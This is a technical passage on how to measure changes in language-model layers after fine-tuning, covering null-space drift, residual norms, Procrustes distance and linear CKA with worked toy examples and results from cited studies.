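Noise and weight decay probably don't explain the whole shift. At the third epoch, the same paper reports an average logit for incorrect tokens of 0.90 with its method and 2.09 with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If only the optimiser were responsible, changing the training objective should not make this much difference. Ordinary learning in earlier layers may also contribute, since it changes the vector that the last layer receives and therefore the average logit.

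Adam could also cause null-space drift. Suppose there are three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is correct. The gradient with respect to the logits is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which sums to zero. Adam's first step on the last layer's weights keeps only the signs, (−1, 1, 1), so one logit rises and two fall by the same amount, which lowers the average logit. With 152,000 tokens, all but one of the logits would fall.

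### Weight drift on random data

Some weight drift occurs even when there is nothing to learn. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) trained a five-layer MLP on random inputs paired with random targets. The weights in the layers after the first became negative on average, both with ReLU and with the smooth activations GELU and SiLU. In a separate test on images, momentum made the weights move faster.

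The weights drift because the gradient is an outer product of errors and inputs, with entries δᵢxⱼ. After the first layer, the inputs are ReLU outputs, which are never negative, and the paper proves that the expected error on an active unit is positive when the later layers have random weights. The gradient entries therefore tend to be positive, so gradient descent lowers the weights. The first layer's inputs have not passed through a non-linearity, so its weights do not drift.

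Here the weights move along the average input, which is a heavily used direction, so this is not null-space drift. The change pushes the values entering the non-linearity below zero. In most of the networks tested, 60% to 80% of these values were negative. The proof covers only early training from random weights, so in fine-tuning it is relevant mainly to newly added layers.

### How the cutoff and sample size set the null space

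Real activations rarely leave an exact null space, so its measured size depends on the cutoff. In *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026) set aside the strongest input directions, which together hold 99% of the energy, and treat the rest as null. They then train only in the null directions to protect the model's reasoning. The size of the null space varied widely across six layers of Qwen2.5-3B run on mathematics problems.

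| Inputs to | Dimensions | Smallest null space | Largest null space | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projections | 2,048 | 19% (layer 30) | 67% (layer 0) | 34% |
| MLP up-projection | 2,048 | 12% (layer 30) | 56% (layer 6) | 29% |
| MLP down-projection | 11,008 | 15% (layer 24) | 67% (layer 6) | 45% |

Changes in the null directions can still affect the output. For the query, key and value projections, an average of 702 null directions share that 1%, and the other 1,346 directions share the remaining 99%. An update spread evenly over the null directions would therefore move the output about a seventh as far as an equally large update spread evenly over the others.

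A stricter threshold can make the null space much smaller. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and the energy of the kth direction is proportional to 1/k². The null space contains 98.5% of the directions at a threshold of 99%, 87% at 99.9%, and 40% at 99.99%. A few massive activations enlarge the null space, much as a loose threshold does. If a single direction holds 99% of the energy, the 99% rule treats every other direction as null.

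Other cutoffs give quite different answers. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the singular values of the activation covariance matrix that exceed 0.01. A quarter of the way through a Llama model, it finds 57 out of 4,096, which would make almost 99% of the directions null (the paper reports 94.3%). With a fixed cutoff, the count depends on the scale of the activations. Covariance also subtracts the mean, so a coordinate that equals 5 on every input appears unused, even though changing the weights that multiply it would change every output.

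That experiment used only 200 prompts, so if each contributed one vector, at least 95% of the directions would be null whatever the vectors were. Fang and colleagues used every token in long reasoning traces and compared null spaces estimated from different numbers of examples. For most layers, the estimate largely stopped changing beyond 512 examples.

Even a large sample can give a poor estimate if it omits many of the available tokens. *NerVE* (2026) tests whether measures based on the spectrum of MLP activations keep their diagnostic value when they use only some of the tokens. They mostly do before the non-linearity, but after it, correlations that were above 0.84 on the full data fell to 0.34–0.38 for one measure and below 0.24 for another. The paper attributes this to noise in the middle and tail of the spectrum, which is where a null space begins. The down-projection receives the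 activations after the non-linearity, so its null space may be especially hard to estimate.

### The share of real updates

Almost nobody seems to have directly measured what share of a fine-tuned language model's update is null-space drift. The closest published figures, such as those of Qi and colleagues, compare updates with the original weights instead of the inputs. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) also makes this comparison and finds that attention updates lie mostly within the subspace of the pretrained weights, while a larger share of the MLP updates lies outside it. The paper concludes that new knowledge enters the model through the MLP layers. Matrix shape may explain part of the difference, because query and output matrices are often square, and the part outside the subspace is always zero for square matrices.

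Without direct measurements, only rough estimates are possible. For the average query, key and value projection in Fang and colleagues' model, a random update would have 34% of its squared norm in the approximate null space. If the gradient instead lies in the used subspace, its entries are roughly normally distributed, and the null space does not line up with the coordinate axes, about 36% of the squared norm of Adam's first step would be orthogonal to the gradient. That part would be spread fairly evenly, so about 34% of it, or 12% of the total, would fall in the null space. Later steps could add more or less than this, depending on how unequal the input coordinates are.

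## Residual norms and how far a layer's output has moved

The measured null-space share of an update depends heavily on the cutoff chosen between used and unused input directions. Measuring how far the update moves the layer's output needs no cutoff, because it weights each direction by how much the inputs use it. A residual norm gives this movement relative to the size of the old output.

### The fixed-input residual

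Let X contain the layer's inputs on the probe set, one per column. The fixed-input residual is

R = ‖ΔW·X‖_F / ‖W·X‖_F

The relative residual norm is the Frobenius norm of ΔWX divided by that of WX, where the columns of X are all the inputs the layer receives when the original model runs on the probe set. The calculation needs only the fine-tuned model's weights, so that model doesn't have to run. A value of 0.1 means that the layer's output moved by 10% of its original size. The value can exceed 1.

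Null-space drift drops out exactly, because (I − P)X = 0 for the projector P onto the used subspace.

In the four-input toy layer, W is the identity matrix and the inputs are (±2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, ±1, 0, 0). The old outputs have a total squared norm of 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10.

- Update A acts only on the third and fourth coordinates, so its residual is 0.
- Update B, the 90-degree turn, moves (2, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 0, 0), a squared distance of 8, and (0, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, 0, 0, 0), a squared distance of 2. With the two negative inputs the total is 20, and the residual is √(20/10), or about 1.41.
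- Update C deletes the second coordinate, which moves two outputs by 1 each. The residual is √(2/10), or about 0.447.
- Update D has the same effect as C on these inputs, so its residual is also 0.447.

### The squared residual as a trace

The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix Z equals the trace of ZZᵀ, the sum of its diagonal entries. Setting Z = ΔW·X gives

‖ΔW·X‖_F² = tr(ΔW·X·Xᵀ·ΔWᵀ) = N·tr(ΔW·S·ΔWᵀ)

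where N is the number of inputs and S = XXᵀ/N is their second-moment matrix. The entry of S in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ over the inputs. The same step works for W·X, and N cancels:

R² = tr(ΔW·S·ΔWᵀ) / tr(W·S·Wᵀ)

For the toy layer, S is diagonal with entries 2, 0.5, 0 and 0. The zeros remove the contribution of the third and fourth columns of ΔW, where update A makes all its changes. In general, if S has eigenvectors vₖ with eigenvalues λₖ, the numerator is the sum of λₖ‖ΔWvₖ‖². This equals the squared norm of the input-weighted update, ΔWS^(1/2).

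The identity saves a lot of storage because S has n × n entries no matter how many tokens the probe set contains. Researchers can accumulate S in one pass, discard the inputs, and then evaluate any number of updates to the same layer.

It also gives a noise baseline. If the entries of ΔW were random, independent and equally variable, the expected value of ‖ΔW·X‖_F² would be ‖ΔW‖_F²‖X‖_F²/n. In the toy layer, the residual for such an update is about equal to its relative weight change. Update B has a residual of 1.41 against a baseline of 1.00, so it affects the used directions more than a random update of the same size would. Update D affects them less, with a residual of 0.447 against a baseline of 2.18.

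### The in-network residual

The in-network residual compares the two models as they actually run. Give both the same text, record the layer's output at the same token positions in each, and compute

‖W′X′ − WX‖_F / ‖WX‖_F

where X′ contains the inputs that the layer receives in the fine-tuned model. The text has to be fixed in advance, because the models might otherwise write different words and the positions would no longer match.

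Regrouping the three terms of the output change separates the layer's own contribution from changes that come from earlier layers:

W′X′ − WX = W·ΔX + ΔW·X′

The first term is the change the old weights would have passed on. The second is the effect of the update on the new inputs. Comparing it with ΔW·X shows whether null-space drift has become active. In the earlier example where a changed input activates update A, the fixed-input residual is 0, but the in-network residual is 1 because the output moves by 2, equal to its original length.

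The two terms can also cancel. In the earlier example of two linear layers, M⁻¹ in the later layer undoes M in the earlier one, so the later layer's in-network residual is 0 even though its fixed-input residual is generally positive.

Of two fine-tuned models, the one whose weights changed more can have the smaller in-network residuals. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) compares ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a method called T-All, starting from the same model. The average relative weight change per block was 0.504% for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.598% for T-All. But at the last token of the prompt, the hidden state moved by 87.1% of its original norm with ordinary fine-tuning and by only 27.8% with T-All. The reversal appeared in every block measured. Because these residuals are in-network, they don't show which blocks caused the movement.

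The relative size of a change in an MLP's output also depends on whether researchers compare it with that output or with the whole block's. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* finds that MLP outputs in a Llama model were 40–70% as large as the block outputs. A 10% change in such an MLP's output is therefore 4–7% of the block's output.

### The same quantity in quantization

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, and many quantization methods try to keep each layer's output close to the original. They usually minimize the layer reconstruction error, ‖WX − W_qX‖_F², where W_q is the quantized matrix. This is the numerator of the squared fixed-input residual, with the rounding error as the update. *QTIP* (2024) writes it in the trace form, and *Any-Rate* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) also divides by ‖WX‖_F², which gives R².

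The residual norm can also include the change in a layer's inputs. *ReQuant* (2026) explains that a quantized layer receives inputs from other quantized layers, so the GPTAQ method minimises ‖WX − W_qX̃‖_F², where X̃ comes from the partly quantized model.

Quantization also shows why weight distance is the wrong target. Rounding every weight to the nearest allowed value gives the smallest possible ‖ΔW‖_F for a given set of values. GPTQ, a widely used method, instead rounds one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error so far. This changes the weights more but the output less, because it shifts the error towards directions in which the inputs have only small components.

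### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance is what remains of the difference between two sets of activations after the best possible rotation, with reflections also allowed. Let Y and Y′ contain the old and new activations, one input per column. The task is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises ‖Y′ − QY‖_F. As *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) shows, the singular value decomposition solves it directly. If Y′Yᵀ = UΣVᵀ, the best choice is Q = UVᵀ, and the squared residual is

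‖Y‖_F² + ‖Y′‖_F² − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

where the σ's are the singular values of Y′Yᵀ. Researchers often centre both matrices first, by subtracting each coordinate's average over the inputs, and scale each to norm 1. The distance then runs from 0 to √2, or about 1.41. It is a true metric, as *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) proves, so the distance between the first and last of three checkpoints can't exceed the sum of the two steps.

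For the toy layer, the normalised distance agrees with the fixed-input residual on A and nearly agrees on C and D, but gives the opposite answer on B:

| Update | Relative weight change | Fixed-input residual | Normalised Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.12 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.447 | 0.46 |
| D | 2.18 | 0.447 | 0.46 |

Allowing the rotation makes sense for networks trained separately, because their coordinates need not match. A fine-tuned model starts with the original's coordinates, and its later layers still depend on them. If the next layer uses only the first coordinate, update B gives it entirely different information. A non-linearity that acts on each unit separately would also treat the rotated activations differently.

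The information still survives in one sense. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised activations limits the average difference between the outputs of linear decoders. But those decoders are fitted separately to each set of activations, while the next layer in a fine-tuned model inherits its weights from the original model and changes only through training.

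Centring can also hide a change, because it completely removes any shift that is the same on every input. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this kind of shift can reveal the aim of the fine-tuning. For 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics, they averaged the difference between the activations before and after fine-tuning at the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. An AI agent given information derived from these averages identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with the models.

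### A few large values can dominate

Both residuals sum squares, so the largest vectors count most. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that one early layer of Qwen3-4B makes the first token's hidden state hundreds or even thousands of times larger than other tokens'. That state then stays nearly the same across later layers and different inputs.

Suppose one token in a probe set of 1,000 has a vector 1,000 times as long as each of the others. If that vector stays put while every other vector moves by its full length, the residual for the whole set is √999/√1,000,999, or about 3%. Using the median per-token residual, which would be 100% here, is one simple remedy, and leaving out the first token is another.

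Attention and MLP layers usually receive the running vector after a normalisation step that brings tokens to similar lengths, which helps keep long tokens from dominating the fixed-input residuals of their first matrices. A few large coordinates can still dominate a vector after normalisation. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes exceptionally large values in a small number of hidden channels as pervasive.

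Unnormalized distances are even harder to compare. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) measures how hidden states change when a model reuses stored intermediate results instead of recomputing them, which should alter only the rounding. Between the first two layers, the distance rose from 3.45 to 362 in LLaMA-2 and from 25.8 to 902 in Mistral. In Gemma it stayed between 1.0 and 1.4 in all 26 layers, yet Gemma's predictions changed the most. The paper suggests that Gemma's divergence is spread over many layers. Differences in activation scale could also explain much of the contrast.

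### What later layers do with the change

A residual norm weights all output directions equally, but the rest of the network is more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization*, Toftrup, Federici and colleagues (2026) quantized linear layers of Llama 3.2 1B to 4 bits and measured how much the model's predictions shifted. The norm of the layer's output error correlated only weakly with that shift. The correlation was stronger when they weighted the error by how sensitive the predictions were to it, which they estimated from gradients.

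They also tested replacing the weighting with an estimate based only on the layer's inputs, as in the trace identity. This raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 16.05 to 16.83 on Llama 3.2 1B and from 7.06 to 7.37 on Llama 3 8B, but made almost no difference on Qwen3 8B. The plain residual is therefore a usable objective for quantization, though often not the best one. It may be a worse guide for fine-tuning because training, unlike rounding, selects updates for their effect on predictions.

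A large movement in hidden states can be harmless. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) adds an extra training objective to the fine-tuning of diffusion language models, which fill in masked text. After training on school mathematics problems, the model's hidden states on unrelated text had moved further from the original, measured by angle, than they did with ordinary fine-tuning. The model scored 57.5 on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 57.9 for ordinary fine-tuning and 57.4 for the original model. These scores show no sign that the extra movement did damage, though the test is coarse.

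A small change in a layer's output can have a large effect downstream. If the toy layer's second coordinate were ±0.02 instead of ±1, update C would have a residual of only 1%, but a classifier that relied on the sign of that coordinate would lose all the information it needs.

Minder and colleagues found that the direction of a change matters in real models too. In three small models trained on false facts, they restored the fine-tuned activations to their original values along only the direction of the average shift. This clearly worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data. Doing the same along the difference between two randomly chosen activations had almost no effect.

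### The choice of probe inputs

A residual can be small because the probe set misses the inputs on which the model changed. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) fine-tuned the language model BERT on sentence inference and on question answering. In both cases, its activations changed much more on new examples of the task than on random Wikipedia sentences. That comparison used a similarity score instead of a residual.

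In Minder and colleagues' study, narrowly trained models showed recognisable changes on unrelated text. These changes became much weaker when they mixed ordinary text into the training data, even with one ordinary document for every ten on the topic. A probe set of unrelated text can therefore reveal some kinds of fine-tuning and largely miss others. Measuring the residual on both task inputs and general text would show how much of the change is specific to the task.

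### How movement varies with depth

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* is the broadest study of where in a network fine-tuning changes the activations. It covers 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with roughly 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including transformers, a state-space model and a recurrent network. For each run, it averages the activations over the tokens of each of 290 mathematical and relational probe inputs. It then computes the normalised Procrustes distance and 1 − CKA between the original and fine-tuned models at seven depths, and fits a straight line to each set of seven values. A positive slope means change tends to grow towards the output.

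The main experiment has 190 standard runs, covering 38 combinations of model and training objective in five training set-ups each. The slope was positive in 189 runs and −0.03 in the other, which used CodeGen, a model for programming code. Twelve further combinations on larger models also had positive slopes.

The slope can be positive even when some layers moved less than the one before. When Pythia-160m was trained with SimCSE, an objective that teaches a model to recognise two encodings of the same sentence, the distance was 0.13 at the shallowest depth, 1.18 at 40% depth, and 0.57 at the end. Two of the five set-ups favour change in later layers by design, since one gives earlier layers lower learning rates and the other freezes the bottom half of the network. But slopes were also positive with a uniform learning rate.

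Later layers might move more only because they receive larger updates. To test this, the study rescaled each layer's update after every training step so that its norm was 0.1% of the layer's weight norm. This kept the direction of each update but made the relative weight change per step equal across layers. The table gives the Procrustes slopes with standard training and with equal steps.

| Model | Predicting tokens | Predicting masked spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
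|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.265 → 0.238 | 0.234 → 0.239 | 0.546 → 0.668 | 0.639 → 0.666 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 → 0.296 | 0.187 → 0.385 | 0.332 → −0.233 | 0.304 → 0.348 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 → 0.605 | 0.438 → 0.595 | 0.849 → −0.006 | 0.648 → 0.384 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 → 0.000 | 0.179 → 0.018 | 0.418 → −0.106 | 0.283 → −0.236 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 → 0.160 | 0.314 → 0.162 | 0.397 → −0.146 | 0.278 → −0.159 |

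With equal steps, 13 of the 20 slopes stayed positive, although one was only 0.018. These included 10 of the 12 slopes in BERT, OPT and GPT-2, where each block's MLP takes the output of its attention part as input, but only 3 of the 8 in Pythia and CodeGen, which run the two parts in parallel. Larger update sizes in later layers therefore can't fully explain the usual pattern, at least in BERT, OPT and GPT-2.

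The difference between the two designs did not persist in larger models. For next-token prediction with equal steps, the slope was 0.099 in OPT-1.3B and 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B, the reverse of the order in the small versions. Each figure comes from a single run.

Six of the seven slopes that disappeared belong to SimCSE or Barlow Twins, which both train a model by comparing encodings. In these six, the distance at the shallowest depth was at most 0.21 with standard training but between 0.93 and 1.19 with equal steps, out of a maximum of 1.41. The study's explanation is that these objectives give the early layers almost no gradient, so rescaling turns noise into full-sized updates. If so, the flat or falling slopes mainly reflect the control's disruption of the early layers and are weak evidence of where these objectives would naturally cause change.

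Layers with equal relative weight change can also differ in how much their function changes, since the share of null-space drift may differ between them. And because changes from earlier layers can accumulate, outputs could move further at greater depth even if every layer's own map changed by the same amount. Fixed-input residuals at each depth would measure how much each layer's own map changed, but the study does not report them.

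The change looks more concentrated at the last of the seven depths when measured by 1 − CKA than by Procrustes distance. The last depth accounted for 100% of the summed 1 − CKA in OPT-125m and 98% in GPT-2, averaged over objectives and set-ups. For standard next-token training, it accounted for only 56% and 62% of the summed Procrustes distance. Part of the gap arises because 1 − CKA shrinks roughly with the square of a small change, so modest movement in the earlier layers adds almost nothing to the sum.

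## Linear CKA, what it computes and when it misleads

Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares the similarities between inputs' activations before and after fine-tuning, whereas residual norms compare the old and new activations coordinate by coordinate. If inputs that had similar activations before fine-tuning still do afterwards, the CKA score stays high, even if the activations themselves have moved.

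### From similarity matrices to a score

Let X contain the original model's activations and Y the fine-tuned model's, both with one row per input. First subtract from each column its average over the inputs. Then compute two similarity matrices, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry of K in row i and column j is the dot product of the centred activations for inputs i and j. It is positive when the two differ from the average in similar ways and negative when they differ from it in opposite ways. CKA treats each matrix as a single long vector of N² numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

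CKA(X, Y) = tr(KL) / (‖K‖_F ‖L‖_F)

Here tr(KL) is the sum of the products of matching entries in K and L. This sum is never negative for similarity matrices, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

Statisticians have used the same quantity since the 1970s under the name RV coefficient. Kornblith, Norouzi, Lee and Hinton proposed it for neural networks in 2019, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They also point out that tr(KL) equals ‖YᵀX‖_F², which gives an equivalent formula:

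CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

The matrices in this version have one row and one column per dimension of the layer, so their size does not grow with the probe set.

Rotating or reflecting the activations doesn't change CKA, because if Q is orthogonal, then (YQ)(YQ)ᵀ = YQQᵀYᵀ = YYᵀ, so L stays the same. Multiplying Y by a constant c doesn't change CKA either, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c². Centring removes any vector that fine-tuning adds to every activation. For two layers of equal width, CKA is 1 exactly when Y differs from X only by a rotation or reflection, a uniform scaling and a constant shift.

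Stretching one coordinate more than another changes the linear CKA score. Kornblith and colleagues intended this, and gave a proof that explains why. If a measure stays the same under every invertible linear map, it cannot distinguish between any two sets of linearly independent activations once the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Such a measure would be useless with 290 inputs and a layer of 768 dimensions.

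*POUR* (2025), a paper on machine unlearning, treats CKA's invariance to scale as an advantage because training noise can shrink or enlarge all features together. But scale can matter in a fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning halved the activations entering an unchanged output head, the logits would halve (apart from any bias) and the predictions would become less confident, but CKA would still be 1.

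### CKA on the toy layer

Before fine-tuning, the four-input toy layer returns its input unchanged. For the inputs (±2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, ±1, 0, 0), K has four entries of size 4, four of size 1 and eight zeros, so ‖K‖_F = √68. Update C sets the second coordinate to zero, so the entries of size 1 become zero in L. Then ‖L‖_F = 8 and tr(KL) = 64, which gives a CKA score of 64/(8√68) ≈ 0.970.

The table adds a fifth update, which deletes the first coordinate. It also repeats the calculation with first inputs of (±10, 0, 0, 0).

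| Update | Residual, inputs ±2 and ±1 | CKA | Residual, inputs ±10 and ±1 | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (null-space drift) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B (90-degree turn) | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| C (deletes the second coordinate) | 0.447 | 0.970 | 0.0995 | 0.99995 |
| D (A and C together) | 0.447 | 0.970 | 0.0995 | 0.99995 |
| Deletes the first coordinate | 0.894 | 0.243 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

A correctly scores 1, because none of its outputs changed. B also scores 1, even though every output moved by more than its own length and an unchanged next layer would receive the rotated vectors.

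C and D score 0.970 although one of the two features has gone, so a score of 0.97 does not mean "97% the same". *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes the general point that CKA's numerical values have no intuitive meaning. With the larger first input, losing the same feature barely lowers the score. The residual also falls, but it still shows a 10% movement.

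### Why the largest directions dominate

Writing CKA in terms of eigenvectors shows where this comes from. Let K have eigenvalues λᵢ with eigenvectors uᵢ, and let L have eigenvalues μⱼ with eigenvectors wⱼ. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·wⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²)

Each λᵢ is proportional to the variance of the activations along one direction, known as a principal component. A direction that fine-tuning does not change contributes λᵢ² to the numerator, so a direction with a tenth of another's variance has a hundredth of its weight. In the toy layer with inputs ±2 and ±1, the first coordinate has 80% of the variance but 94% of the weight. If its inputs are ±10 instead of ±2, it has 99% of the variance and 99.99% of the weight.

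*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes a real example from *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). Removing low-variance principal components made classifiers trained on the activations significantly less accurate, but CKA was not sensitive to the removal.

In language models, a few directions can determine the CKA score. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) computed CKA between neighbouring layers of Llama 2 chat models, then compared the same layers using only the top three principal components of each. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.88 to 0.94 across five datasets. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 0.86 to 0.95 on four datasets and 0.41 on the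 fifth. Each layer has thousands of dimensions, so nearly all of its directions could change without much effect on the ranking of layers.

### Changes from earlier layers

Like the in-network residual, CKA normally reflects every change that earlier layers pass on, so a low score at one layer doesn't show that this layer's weights changed. Computing CKA from WX and W′X removes both the influence of earlier layers and null-space drift.

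In the usual version, null-space drift can lower the CKA score. Suppose the toy layer has received update A, which quadruples the third coordinate, and an earlier layer now sets that coordinate to 0.5 for the inputs (±2, 0, 0, 0) and −0.5 for (0, ±1, 0, 0). CKA between the toy layer's old and new outputs would be 0.993 with its original weights, but it is 0.458 with update A. On the old inputs, the same update gives a score of 1.

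The language model ALBERT offers a test of what a CKA curve can show about weight changes, because all its layers share one set of weights and so receive the same update. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, compared ALBERT before and after fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks. The early layers remained similar to those of the original model, while the later ones were largely dissimilar to any of its layers. Differences in weight change cannot explain this drop in similarity. The inputs to each layer differed, and changes accumulated from layer to layer.

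### Too few inputs

CKA is usually above zero even for unrelated activations. The diagonal entries of K and L are squared lengths, which are always positive, so their products add up even when the products of the other entries cancel. The effect is larger with few inputs, because the diagonal then makes up a large part of each matrix.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two unrelated random matrices with N rows each and P₁ and P₂ columns:

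CKA ≈ P₁P₂ / √((P₁² + (N + 1)P₁)(P₂² + (N + 1)P₂))

If both have P columns, this simplifies to P/(P + N + 1). For 290 inputs, it gives 0.73 when P is 768 and 0.93 when P is 4,096. An original model and its fine-tuned version start near 1, so this bias mostly affects the bottom of the scale. If fine-tuning completely scrambled a 4,096-dimensional layer of this kind, the score would still be 0.93, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 would cover more than half of the available range.

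Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which reduces the bias. As a rough guide, P can be replaced by the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which estimates how many directions share the variance. With a participation ratio of 20 and 290 inputs, unrelated activations would score only about 0.06. A low participation ratio keeps the bias small, but it also means that a few directions dominate the score.

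Murphy and colleagues tested the bias by comparing a 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. Under the approximation, the score should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. Ordinary CKA did rise steeply with the number of columns, while a debiased version correctly showed no similarity.

They also compared image-recognition networks with human brain scans for 720 images. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the images barely lowered ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled scans and slightly positive for the correctly matched ones.

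### Debiasing and its limits

The debiased version sets the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ to zero, giving K̃ and L̃, and corrects for the effect of centring. Let k and l be the sums of all the entries of K̃ and L̃, and let s be the dot product of their row sums. The numerator of CKA becomes

H(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + kl/((N − 1)(N − 2)) − 2s/(N − 2)] / (N(N − 3))

and the score is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K)·H(L, L)). It can be slightly negative when the activations are unrelated.

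Debiased CKA is still noisy when the sample is small. On the toy layer's four inputs, the debiased score for update C is exactly 1, which is worse than the ordinary 0.970. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between vision models became stable at about 10,000 images. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) averages the terms of CKA over small batches when the probe set is too large to hold in memory. This works only with the debiased terms, because averaging biased terms would keep the small-batch bias no matter how many batches were used.

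Shuffling the rows of Y shows what score unrelated activations would get on the same data. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) did this with 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions, and the debiased score was at most 0.00054. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) use shuffling to correct any similarity measure. They shuffle many times, take a high percentile of the resulting scores as the new zero, and rescale higher scores so that the maximum stays at 1.

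When Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to earlier findings that image and language models become more alike as they grow, most of the trend disappeared for CKA and similar global measures, because wider layers had been raising the scores. The models still had similar sets of close neighbours for each input.

Recording only some of a network's neurons causes a second bias. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) explains that repeated neurons inflate the score in the same way as repeated inputs, and *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) derives both effects. This second bias is a serious problem for brain recordings, but when a fine-tuning study uses every dimension of a layer, only the bias from the inputs remains.

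Two papers that report "CKA" may have computed different things. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) found 12 variants of CKA in five code repositories. The variants gave widely different scores for the same pair of datasets, and no simple rescaling converted one variant's scores into another's.

### What counts as one input

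A language model produces a vector for every token, so researchers have to decide what each row of X represents. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) uses the last token of each input. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) uses a separate row for each token. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* averages over the tokens of each input.

There seems to be no systematic comparison of these choices, but they can give different results. If fine-tuning adds an independent random vector to each of 100 tokens, their average moves a tenth as far as a typical token. If it adds the same vector to all 100, the average moves as far as each token. Averaging therefore gives more weight to changes that affect every token in a text in the same way.

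Giving each token a row keeps the token-level changes, but rows from the same text resemble one another. With 290 texts of 100 tokens each, X has 29,000 rows. Debiasing removes only the comparison of each row with itself, so the rows still count as 29,000 independent inputs when there are far fewer. Using only the last token of each text avoids this dependence and captures the vector from which the model predicts the next token, but it can miss changes at every earlier position.

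### Very large activations

The few very large activations that can dominate a residual affect CKA even more, because CKA squares the variances. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found them mostly at the start of a text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops, and always in the same few dimensions.

Suppose each text has 100 tokens, every token has its own row, and the first token's vector is the same in every text and 100 times as long as the others. The difference between first tokens and all other tokens then accounts for about 99% of the variance. Even if fine-tuning replaced the activations of all tokens except the first with unrelated ones, CKA would still be about 0.9999. A ratio of 100 is modest compared with that of the first-token states in Qwen3-4B described earlier.

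Averaging over tokens doesn't solve the problem when texts differ in length. If the first token's vector has norm 1,000 and the others have norm 1, the first token contributes a vector of norm 100 to the average for a 10-token text, but only 50 for a 20-token text. The score would then depend mainly on text length, which fine-tuning cannot change.

Some models are much more prone to this than others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B and one of the OLMo models. In middle layers with such large values, one or two principal components explained 50–90% of the variance, while models without them needed hundreds. If a single component accounts for 90% of the variance and stays fixed, CKA cannot fall below about 0.988, whatever happens to the other directions.

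These large values could also distort comparisons between layers. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* reports that they appear in shallow layers, persist through the middle of the network and diminish in the final layers. CKA might therefore stay high through the middle and fall at the end, even if the rest of the activations changed gradually. GPT-2 models also have large activations, so this effect could partly explain why the change in GPT-2 looked more concentrated at the last measured depth by 1 − CKA than by Procrustes distance.

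No study seems to have tested this directly by computing CKA between a model and its fine-tuned version at every layer, with and without the largest dimensions. The closest is *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares a language model's activations on clean and altered text and drops the five highest-variance dimensions before computing CKA. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) measured the effect on cosine similarity instead of CKA. In two Gemma 3 models, a single huge dimension substantially inflated the similarity between languages, so the study set it to zero.

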